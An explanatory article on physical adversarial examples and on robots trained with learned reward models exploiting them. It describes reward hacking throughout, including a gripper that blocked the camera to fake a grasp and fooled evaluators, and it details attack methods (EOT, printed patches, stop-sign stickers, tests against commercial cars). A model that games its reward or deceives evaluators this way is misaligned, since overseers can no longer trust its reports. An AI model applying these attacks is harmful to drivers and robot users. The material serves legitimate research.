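# Physical-world adversarial examples and what they show about robots trained on learned rewards

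## From altered pixels to physical actions

Physical-world adversarial examples are objects, printed pictures or markings that cause an image-recognition network to give a wrong answer when a camera photographs them. Researchers have studied them since about 2016, mainly as a security problem for systems such as driverless cars. They are also relevant to training robots, some of which now learn from a score that a separate network assigns to camera footage of each attempt. Such a robot can raise its score by doing the task or by producing footage that the network misjudges. It cannot edit the pixels directly, so it can change the footage only by moving its body and the things it touches. Experiments with printed objects and stickers partly show how far a robot under that restriction can still learn to get high scores for tasks it has not done.

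### Classifiers, policies and rewards

An image classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture. The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using a large collection of labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an ordinary classifier, a phone app that labels a printed picture of a washing machine "washer" when someone points the camera at it.

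An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen by search so that a trained network gives a wrong output. In the illustration with which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies*, open their slides, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Once the attacker has added a faint speckle, the label changes to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person would hardly notice the difference. The speckle comes from a formula. Let x be the image, y its true label and J(x, y) a measure of how badly the classifier does on it. The attacker computes the gradient of J, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that makes the classifier do worse, and shifts each pixel a small distance ε that way:

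x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the network's internals and gradients. A black-box attacker has only the network's outputs. The panda attack is also untargeted because any wrong label counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output. Fooling a learned reward is closer to a targeted attack because the error must raise the reward.

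Authors disagree on whether an adversarial example must look normal to people. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require that it look like a valid input to a human. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, require only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. The broader definition suits robots better, since nothing in a robot's training rewards it for making misleading footage look normal.

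A policy is the trained rule a robot or agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A thermostat follows a similar but hand-written rule, such as turning the heating on below 19 degrees. A robot's policy is usually a neural network that converts camera images and joint positions into motor commands. It typically works by closed-loop control, choosing each action after observing the result of the last one, as a driver keeps correcting the wheel. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each attempt, the robot receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely.

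For many tasks, the reward is hard to write as a formula. One alternative is to train a network, called a reward model, to score how well a robot did the task, and then use its scores to train a policy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes doing this for a simulated robot learning a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, the reward model learned to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on the predictions. About 900 choices were enough, and they took less than an hour of the person's time. The policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so nobody checked most of what the reward model scored.

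Newer reward models score camera images against a written instruction, and *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers increasingly use them to fine-tune robot policies. These models make obvious mistakes. In one case from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, gave five out of five to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey hanging in the gripper above a towel, not clearly placed on it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) finds that general vision-language models often label attempts successful too early. A false high score is a high score for an attempt in which the robot did not do the task. The monkey's score was an ordinary error that nobody had searched for. If training had steered a policy towards that pose because of its score, the same image would count as an adversarial example found by the training algorithm.

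### From an action to a score

Write a for the sequence of actions that a robot carries out. The actions leave the world in a physical state s(a), with the arm here and the cup there. Between that state and the network stand the camera and the conditions of the moment, which together apply a transformation t. The reward model receives the image t(s(a)) and returns the score

r(t(s(a))).

Viewpoint, distance, lighting and camera noise vary between attempts, so t is a random draw from a transformation distribution T, which gives the probabilities of the possible conditions. When the reward model scores a video, s(a) is the whole sequence of states.

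The set A of everything the robot is able to do is its action space. The reachable inputs are the images that some permitted sequence can produce:

{ t(s(a)) : a in A, t possible under T }.

Security researchers often treat the actions an attacker can take and the inputs the attacker can present to a model as one set. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), for instance, describes an attacker's action space as the kind of inputs the attacker can present to the model. The two sets are worth separating for a robot, because the robot selects a movement, then physics and optics determine the resulting image.

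The attacker in the panda example changes the pixels directly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, and the attacker may adjust every one of them within the limit ε. By contrast, fourteen numbers describe a scene containing a robot arm with seven joints and a gripper, and one loose rigid object: seven joint angles, one gripper opening, and six numbers for the object's position and orientation. If the camera and lighting stay fixed, the reachable images form a fourteen-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and an image altered by a perturbation computed pixel by pixel will almost never lie on that surface.

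Adam Gleave, the lead author of the slides, also had a practical reason for thinking the pixel attacker a poor model of threats to robots. He told Filan (2020) in an interview that nobody can normally add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensor, and that anyone who could would have easier ways to break the robot. He and his colleagues instead studied adversarial policies, which are trained to make another network fail by acting in a shared environment, without altering that network's input directly. An adversarial policy's body limits what it can show its victim. In their simulator, two limbs could not pass through each other, joints had a restricted range, and a goalkeeper that left its area lost the game.

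A physical attack, meaning an adversarial example made by changing objects in the world, falls between editing pixels and acting through a robot. The attacker cannot make what Kurakin and colleagues call "fine-grained per-pixel modifications" to the data, but can print any pattern on a sheet of paper. A robot arm cannot repaint a cup, but it can move within the camera's view, which a sticker cannot. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to pick things up learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the target, which looked like a grasp on screen. This fooled human evaluators, but it still shows that an ordinary arm in front of a fixed camera can produce a misleading picture. To fix the problem, the researchers left the robot unchanged and added thick white lines to the image, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

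### The policy as an adversary of its reward model

Adversarial examples are usually discussed as the work of a hostile outsider. Gleave and colleagues add a concern about adversaries inside the system, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimizes a reward model "is an adversary for the reward model". FAR AI, a research nonprofit that Gleave co-founded, develops the point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which calls the system in training the main system and the network that supplies its feedback the helper. Since the main system is trained to raise the helper's output, exploiting the helper is "part of the training objective", and the two have an "inherently adversarial relationship".

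Written out, the argument is short. Training looks for a policy π that maximizes the average score

E[ r(t(s(a))) ], with a drawn from π and t from T.

This expression has no term for whether the robot did the task. An attacker can design a printed object with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that optimizes an object's appearance for its average effect over a distribution of transformations t. The attacker maximizes E[ f(t(m)) ], where m is the object's appearance and f is the network's confidence in the wrong label. The two expressions have the same form, except that the optimizer controls an appearance in the attacker's case and a movement in the robot's.

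The robot does not need to intend any of this. FAR AI notes that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights in small steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which predates the slides, described a learner as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function" and gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. It treated adversarial examples against learned rewards as one special case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. Gilmer and colleagues make the same connection from a security perspective by classing adversarial robustness under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once someone optimizes for it.

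Unlike an attacker, who gains only from errors, a policy gains just as much from a high score it earns by doing the task. If doing the task is the easiest way to get a high score, training may raise the score for a long time without exploiting the reward model's errors. The argument therefore shows that a policy has an incentive to exploit those errors, but not that it is able to. FAR AI rates incentive and ability separately, in a table it labels subjective. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, it rates the incentive to exploit as high, the ability as medium and the overall risk as high. For imitation learning, where the system copies demonstrations rather than trying to raise a score, it also rates the ability as medium, but the incentive as low. FAR AI acknowledges that people can correct a reward model during training, but expects that a policy may exploit the model faster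 than people can correct it.

### Existence, survival and discovery

The main doubt about the argument is whether a robot could produce adversarial inputs through its own movements. Most of those that researchers know how to compute are pixel patterns, and perhaps no movement of an arm produces anything like them. Even printed patterns may stop working when the camera moves. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed printed stop signs carrying such patterns from two distances. With one common method, 32% of the attacks stopped working at half a metre and 86% at a metre and a half. They asked whether anyone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, adversarial examples might be little more than a curiosity. Researchers have since shown that such examples can exist. *Beyond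 Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from virtually any perspective. But *VIPA* (2026) still warns that capturing a real image can easily erase a subtle perturbation, and *AdvScene* (2026) still calls robustness to viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing and sensor noise a central challenge.

A policy can exploit its reward model only if three conditions hold. First, some sequence a in A must leave the task undone but still receive a high score r(t(s(a))) for some t. Second, the score must stay high when averaged over T and when the movement varies slightly, since no motor repeats a motion exactly. Third, starting from the policy's initial behaviour, the training algorithm must try such sequences often enough within the available attempts for their scores to shift the policy towards them.

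Each condition can fail while the others hold. A stop sign that fools a detector only from up to half a metre away meets the existence condition but not the survival condition. FAR AI mentions a typographic attack against CLIP, an OpenAI image classifier, in which someone places a misleading written word in view. A robot with a pen could in principle write such a word for its reward model, in letters large enough to withstand any change of lighting. But random arm movements almost never spell a word, so discovery would fail because trial and error would almost never produce the score that reinforces the trick. An agent that plans might avoid this obstacle. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* imagines one that reads the reward model's weights, uses gradients to find states that score extremely well, and then looks for actions that lead to those states. The essay's author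 is much less sure that the problem is fundamental for agents that cannot plan in this way.

Physical attacks are good evidence about survival, because every successful one has passed through a real camera. They are somewhat weaker evidence about existence. They prove that a network can go badly wrong on images of real scenes, so having to act through the world does not in itself prevent such errors, but a robot arm and a printer can produce different scenes. Failed attacks are weak evidence in the other direction. Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when they computed their patterns, so they described their success rate as a lower bound on what a more specialized attack could achieve.

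Physical attacks reveal little about whether a robot would discover adversarial examples during training. Kurakin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's architecture and weights and could finish computing the adversarial image before printing it. A robot in ordinary reinforcement learning receives one score, or a short series of scores, for each attempt. It gets no gradient from the score back through the camera and the physics to its motors, and it learns nothing about movements it never tries. FAR AI correctly notes that many algorithms for generating adversarial examples are very simple compared with the networks they defeat, but the simplest, like the panda formula, rely on the pixel gradients that the robot lacks. Evidence on discovery has to come from experiments in which the robot searches by acting, such as the one in which Luo and colleagues trained a robot on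 a learned reward and it increasingly opened the wrong drawer.

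## How a printed object fools a classifier from many viewpoints

### Crops, printouts and stop signs

Researchers had some evidence that adversarial images were fragile before anyone had photographed one. Working only with digital files, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, computed the smallest pixel changes they could find that pushed the correct label out of a classifier's top five answers. These changes reduced the top-five accuracy of three networks to about 1% or less on a standard set of test photographs. When the researchers cropped each altered image to the object it showed, accuracy rose to between 78% and 83%, at most about four points below its level without an attack.

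One explanation for why cropping weakens an adversarial pattern is that, near a given image, a classifier's score for a label is roughly a linear function of the pixels. If x is the image and η the added pattern, the score is about w · x + w · η, where w holds a weight for each pixel. The attacker chooses η so that the second term cancels much of the first. A crop c changes the score to w · c(x) + w · c(η). The first term hardly changes, because the network has learned from objects in many positions and at many sizes. The second term shrinks, because the network has not learned to respond to η the same way wherever it appears.

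Cropping recovered so much accuracy partly because the changes were the smallest that could fool the classifier, which made them the easiest to undo. With changes of a fixed size near the limit of visibility, cropping recovered 30 to 40 points of accuracy. Luo and colleagues also computed patterns for an already cropped image. These fooled the classifier on that crop, but a different crop undid them.

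Kurakin and colleagues added a camera the following year, printing pairs of clean and altered images on an office printer and photographing the sheets with a phone. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They deliberately left lighting and angle loosely controlled, but they worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page. The classifier was Inception v3, which Google had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

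They compared three ways of computing the pattern. The fast method is the one-step formula behind the panda example. The basic iterative method repeats that formula in small steps, and the least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the label that the network considers least probable. For each method they measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that had fooled the network but were labelled correctly after being printed and photographed. The table gives this rate for about a hundred randomly chosen images in each condition, with the limit ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

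| Method | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

The fast method, the crudest of those tested, survived photography best. At ε = 16, Inception v3 mislabelled about 64% of the photographs of images altered this way, compared with 20% of the photographs of clean ones. The iterative least-likely-class method was far stronger on the digital files, cutting the network's accuracy to 1% at the same ε, but it lost most of its effect when the images were photographed. When the researchers selected only images on which the attack had already succeeded with high confidence, this method's destruction rate rose from 72.2% to 87.5%. They suspected that the iterative methods reach such confidence by fitting exact pixel values that a photograph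 does not preserve. Their tests with artificial distortions fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the adversarial patterns, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of those made by iterative methods.

These figures count any wrong label as a success, and they come from one nearly fixed view. Lu and colleagues varied the view, and the previous section describes their stop-sign results. Their detector had trouble with ordinary signs too, finding 65% of the unaltered printouts at half a metre and only 28% at a metre and a half, so an attack had little left to suppress at the longer distance. When the researchers used the fast method against a traffic-sign classifier, the attack worked better from further away, with the destruction rate falling from 70% at half a metre to 22% at a metre and a half. They attributed this to the coarser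 patterns that their classifier attacks produced, which a camera can still resolve at a greater distance. Each pattern seems to have worked best at a particular distance.

They also fixed poster-sized printouts to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, an error the researchers attributed to low resolution. A car that took a majority vote over successive frames would have stopped, and they concluded that such patterns might pose little threat to moving vehicles. But every pattern in the study came from a method that optimizes a single image, so the results did not rule out a pattern designed for many views. By December of the same year, three of the four researchers had changed their position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool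 Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) described patterns that fooled two standard detectors across video sequences, though they required large changes to the image. The three also made physical objects that worked.

### Expectation over transformation

A more general answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who introduced expectation over transformation. The method is easiest to follow from the ordinary targeted attack, which solves this problem:

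maximize over m: log P(y* | m), subject to ‖m − m₀‖ < ε

Here m₀ is the original image, m is the altered one, and y* is the label the attacker wants. P(y* | m) is the probability that the network assigns to that label, and ‖m − m₀‖ is the size of the change. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which m is best. The objective covers only one image, so the optimizer will use any detail that raises the probability, including details that would stop working if the image shifted by one pixel.

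The first modification replaces the single image with an average over the transformation distribution T:

maximize over m: E[ log P(y* | t(m)) ], with t drawn from T

A detail now helps only if it raises the average log-probability over the views in T. The logarithm matters more here than before because raising the probability of "rifle" from 1% to 10% in a bad view adds as much to the average as raising it from 10% to 100% in a better one. The optimization therefore favors improving the views where the attack fails badly.

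The second modification concerns visibility. A fixed limit on ‖m − m₀‖ makes sense when m is the image itself. For a solid object, m is a texture, meaning the flat colour pattern that wraps around the shape, and a change in the texture file says little about how different the object looks to a camera. Athalye and colleagues therefore measure the change after the transformation and subtract it as a penalty:

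maximize over m: E[ log P(y* | t(m)) − λ ‖LAB(t(m)) − LAB(t(m₀))‖₂ ], with t drawn from T

LAB converts an image to a colour space in which the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The subscript 2 denotes that distance. The number λ sets how heavily visible change is penalized, so lowering it allows a more obvious pattern that fools the classifier more often.

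T contains infinitely many views, so the algorithm can only estimate this average. It repeatedly draws a small batch of random transformations, computes the gradient for each, and changes m slightly in the average direction. For solid objects, each batch held 40 views. Because new poses were slow to compute, the algorithm could reuse most of a batch as long as at least eight views were new. A pattern that happens to suit one batch has no lasting advantage, because later batches contain other views.

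The gradient has to pass from the classifier's input back to the texture, and for a solid object a 3D renderer stands between the two. Ordinary renderers do not supply gradients. But once the pose, lighting and camera position are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the whole rendering reduces to

t(m) = Mm + b,

where the matrix M records which points of the texture appear at which points of the picture, and b contains the background. Renderers already compute these correspondences, and the researchers modified one to output them. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the texture as Mᵀg, where g is the classifier's ordinary gradient with respect to the pixels of the picture. In other words, whatever change the classifier's gradient asks for at a pixel goes back to the bits of texture that coloured it. M and b have to be computed afresh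 for every pose.

Printing also introduces colour errors. The colours from the commercial 3D printer differed visibly from those in the file and varied from one print to the next, so a correction table would not have been reliable. Athalye and colleagues instead treated wrong colours as one more random transformation. When optimizing for printed objects, they scaled the picture's brightness by anything from one half to two, multiplied each colour channel by its own factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and added colour shifts and camera noise. This model of a printer and camera is crude, but it only has to be broad enough to cover how the real ones behave, and the optimizer never needs a gradient through them.

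The method also undermines the defence that the 2015 cropping experiments suggested, which is to crop or shift the classifier's input at random. This protects against a pattern made for one crop, but an attacker who knows about the random crops can include them in T.

### Results on Inception v3

The flat-image test used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with a randomly chosen target label. The transformations were rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, changes of brightness, and noise. Over 1,000 random transformations per image, Inception v3 gave the adversarial versions the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it labelled the original images correctly 70% of the time.

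Athalye and colleagues took ten 3D models, including a dog, a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, and chose 20 random target labels for each. The classifier gave the resulting 200 textured objects their target labels in 83.4% of simulated views on average. The rate varied widely between objects, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of objects that did much worse.

They then printed two objects, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each.

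| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When the altered versions missed their target label, many still received a related one. The turtle's most frequent labels after "rifle" were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", in that order, and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The textures apparently contained something that the network associates with guns or coffee in general, and their effect did not depend only on a quirk of one label.

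Two printed objects are enough to show that an adversarial object can keep fooling a classifier as the viewpoint changes, but not how often an attacker would succeed with an arbitrary object and target. The evidence is also stronger for changes in angle than in distance. The simulated views covered every rotation, but the farthest camera position was only a fifth farther away than the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The researchers took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving them up and down, without measuring the range of distances.

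### Other classifiers and newer models

Inception v3 dates from 2015, and the attacker in these experiments had full access to it. An object made to fool one network may not fool another. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) first adjusted the colour and position of each point on an object's surface, as earlier attacks had, to fool a classifier called ResNet-101. ResNet-101 then gave the objects the target label in 99.9% of simulated views, but each of ten other classifiers did so in fewer than 9%. The optimizer could change thousands of surface points separately, and it had fitted the objects to the peculiarities of a single network.

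Their own method, TT3D, restricts this freedom. It uses photographs of an object from several sides to fit a neural radiance field, a model that stores the object's colour and density at each point in space. The attack then alters the parameters the model uses to generate colours, so that neighbouring points change together. The success rate on ResNet-101 fell to 89%, but on the ten other classifiers it rose to between 52% and 89%. Objects made for a second network, DenseNet-121, transferred less well, with success rates between 36% and 71%. The same objects also affected models built for other tasks. A captioning model included the target word in 32% of its captions.

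Huang and colleagues printed 20 of these objects and filmed each one against three different backgrounds while slowly circling it with a phone. Between 76% and 92% of the frames produced the target label. This is a larger physical test than the turtle and the baseball, but the 200 frames of one short film are too similar to count as 200 separate trials, and the percentages are for the network each object was made to fool. In simulation, switching to MeshLab, a renderer that the optimization had not used, lowered the success rate on ResNet-101 from 89% to 61%.

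More recent work has used printed objects to attack robot policies. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacked four vision-language-action models, networks that convert camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Its optimizer searches for a texture that makes the model's actions differ as much as possible from its actions for the unaltered object. It averages this difference over viewpoints and the frames of a task, giving the most weight to moments of rapid change, such as the start of a grasp. The program renders the scene with a standard physics simulator, draws the object with a second renderer that supplies gradients, and pastes the object into the scene.

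In simulation, the OpenVLA model's average failure rate rose from 24% to 88%, and that of π0.5, a newer model, rose from 3% to 69%. Random noise on the same objects raised the rates only to 31% and 7%. JPEG compression, blur and added noise hardly reduced the effect, though they had greatly weakened the iterative patterns of 2016. A likely reason is that a texture optimized over many frames and views depends less on fine detail.

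With 3D-printed objects and a real robot arm, about 67% of attempts failed. Flat printed patches caused failures in 41% to 51% of attempts, and in 50% to 57% when Chen and colleagues optimized them with EOT. These rates can't be compared directly with the turtle's 82%, because a robot can fail a task by drifting off course in any direction, while the turtle had to make the classifier output one particular label out of a thousand. They are still evidence that the basic result was not limited to classifiers from 2015. The attacks still transferred only partly between models. In simulation, textures made for OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail in 28% to 37% of attempts, depending on the type of task, about half the rate of textures made for π0.5 itself.

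### The price of robustness

An attacker who wants a pattern to work under more conditions generally has to make it more visible. For example, Athalye and colleagues note that resisting rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than resisting rotation, shifts and rescaling together. They measured an average change of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for the simulated solid objects, about a hundred times larger, but the classifier still gave the solid objects the attacker's chosen label less often.

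Both figures are straight-line distances per pixel in LAB space, so they have the same units. The direction of the difference is more reliable than the factor of a hundred, which only roughly indicates how much more change a wider range of views requires. The researchers used one fixed λ for all the flat images but tried four values for each pairing of object and target, so the penalty for visible change was not the same for both groups. The groups also differ in more than the range of views, since one consists of photographs and the other of textured models on plain backgrounds.

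Fooling a classifier from many viewpoints is difficult partly because different views call for different patterns. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated gripper that has a camera on its wrist and has learned to reach for a soup can. They designed a texture for a mustard bottle that would draw the gripper to the bottle instead, starting from distances between 25 and 80 centimetres. From far away the camera captures only coarse patches of colour, while close up it also captures fine detail. Optimizing for all distances at once can create conflicting goals that weaken the attack, so they optimized the coarse pattern first, using distant views, and then refined the detail using closer ones. In the earlier stop-sign experiments, coarser patterns also worked better from further away.

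With the moving camera, unlike with the turtle, the texture affects which views come next, because it changes where the gripper goes. The transformation distribution therefore depends on the texture, so Lee and colleagues have to rebuild it throughout the optimization by running the policy for a few steps and recording the resulting views.

Later experiments varied how much an object's appearance could change. When Huang and colleagues raised the penalty for departing from the original appearance, their attack succeeded less often. Chen and colleagues found that failure rates rose as they let the texture's colours differ more from the originals, from 16 to 32 to 64 steps on a scale of 255. Even the smallest limit caused many failures, so a robust attack does not always require a glaring pattern. *VIPA*, which projects a pattern of light onto an object, also balances success against visibility.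 Its algorithm checks the least successful combination of viewpoint and classifier, which reveals failures that an average could hide. If that combination falls short of a set confidence, or the visible change is still below a set threshold, the algorithm strengthens the attack. Otherwise, it makes the pattern less visible.

Optimizing over a wider distribution of transformations can also help a pattern fool an unfamiliar classifier. In tests on digital images, *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that patterns transferred better as the optimization covered more flexible geometric changes, from simple shifts up to full changes of perspective. Going beyond perspective did not necessarily improve the results. A wider distribution also makes a working pattern harder to find. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*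 (2025), which deals with traffic signs, limits its simulated changes of angle to 35 degrees and of lightness to 20%, because the optimizer has difficulty settling on a working pattern when the transformations are too complex. If the distribution is wide enough, no working pattern exists. Athalye and colleagues mention the extreme case of a transformation that sets every pixel to a random value, which leaves nothing of the object in the picture.

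## Patches and road-sign stickers in the laboratory and on deployed systems

### Adversarial patches

The turtle's texture covered the whole object, but the optimization penalized departures from a turtle's normal colours. An attacker can instead change one small region as much as a printer allows and leave the rest of the scene alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes a classifier output a chosen label when the sticker appears somewhere in the picture. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a sticker designed for the label "toaster" on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

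Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x after the patch p, turned and scaled by t, has replaced the pixels at location l. The optimizer looks for the patch that maximizes

E[ log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t)) ], with x, l and t drawn at random.

The patch is optimized with the EOT objective, but without a penalty for visible change. The objective also averages over background images and locations, so the patch cannot depend on a particular scene. An attacker can finish it without knowing where anyone will put it, and can share it as a file for others to print.

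Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classification is set up. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so a network has to learn which object is the most prominent. They believe the patch works by being more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster, inserted in the same way, was much less effective. They expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster where the patch lay and handle the rest of the scene normally. A reward model that gives a whole image one score is more like the classifier, since a disturbance in one corner can change the score for the entire scene.

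A patch that produces a chosen label in any scene has to be relatively large. Another group had fooled a classifier on most of its test images by changing a single pixel in each, but those images were only 32 pixels wide, any wrong label counted, and every image needed its own change. Brown and colleagues also tried their printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not used in the design. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the image. They suggested that this might be partly because they had not restricted the patch to colours that print well.

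### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added that restriction and several others. They wanted stickers that would make a classifier label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. Their optimizer balances how large the pattern is, how well a printer can reproduce it, and how reliably it produces the target label across many pictures of the sign.

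A mask controls where the stickers go. It is a grid of zeros and ones, and multiplying the pattern by it removes everything outside the permitted area. The permitted area lies within the sign because an attacker cannot control the background, which changes as a car approaches. The mask also lets the attacker choose the stickers' outline, and Eykholt and colleagues used shapes resembling graffiti and abstract art, which most drivers would ignore.

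For each colour in the pattern, the printing term multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours the printer can make. This penalty is zero if the colour matches a printable one exactly and large if it is far from all of them. Athalye and colleagues had instead treated colour errors as random variation that the pattern must withstand.

For the third term, the researchers photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial crops and brightness changes. They preferred real photographs because a simulation can miss physical effects. The algorithm turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture, so a single set of stickers has to work in all of them.

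They tested the results on two classifiers of their own, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The table counts only cases in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

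| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Distance and angle alone clearly do not protect a classifier, but some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "stop" 31%. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand to match the crops used in designing the attack. When they let the crop vary, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, while the rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%. The rates for the chosen label are the better guide to how a reward model might behave, because a false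 high score requires an error in one particular direction.

Hand cropping also removed the step of finding the sign, which a car has to perform. Lu and colleagues had found that detectors, which do perform that step, were much harder to fool with printed signs. Both groups expected a car to combine several frames before acting, probably by majority vote, but neither had tested a car's own software.

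### Attacks on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from recognizing a real sign. They used four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model year, all from brands that sell well in the United States. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, which made five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each against two publicly available detectors. This gave 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each. The cars' own networks were secret, so an attack could work only if a pattern designed against a public detector also fooled the car's network.

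In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognized the sign every time. The other two attacks, one using the method of Eykholt and colleagues and the other a 2019 method called SIB, succeeded in all three runs against the stop-sign function of the same car. Neither worked on that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when transferring their attacks between research models. The two successes were unexpected, since the original papers reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for these methods.

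Three runs per combination are too few to estimate any single success rate precisely. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour, in bright afternoon light on the roof of a parking structure. But they covered far more commercial systems than earlier work, which had tested one vehicle model at a time.

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that spot. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

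The car's memory makes a sign much harder to hide. A sticker has to defeat the detector throughout the approach, because detecting the sign for about a second is enough for the car to store it. The memory also makes it easier to make a false sign appear, since the car needs to detect it only once.

Wang and colleagues say the memory may be one major reason for the low success rate, but their results suggest it was not the only one. The car without the memory recognized the stop sign in all 18 of its attacked runs, and both successful attacks were on a car with the memory. Many of the patterns probably failed because they fooled the cars' detectors only briefly or not at all.

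### Success per frame and success per system

Earlier studies usually reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, which can overstate or understate the attack's effect on the whole system. If an attack never works in the first half of a car's approach and always works in the second half, its success rate per frame is 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it, so the success rate for the whole system is 0%. If it is meant to make a false sign appear, the car detects the false sign in the second half, so the rate is 100%.

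To generalize this, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack works in stretch j with probability f_j, then

success at hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

success at appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3.1% of the time. An appearing attack, which has to work in only one, succeeds 96.9% of the time. Both rates are about 47 percentage points from the per-frame rate of 50%.

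The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks, measured them frame by frame against the detectors they were designed for, and applied the first formula at ordinary driving speeds.

| Hiding attack | Success per frame | Calculated success per system |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
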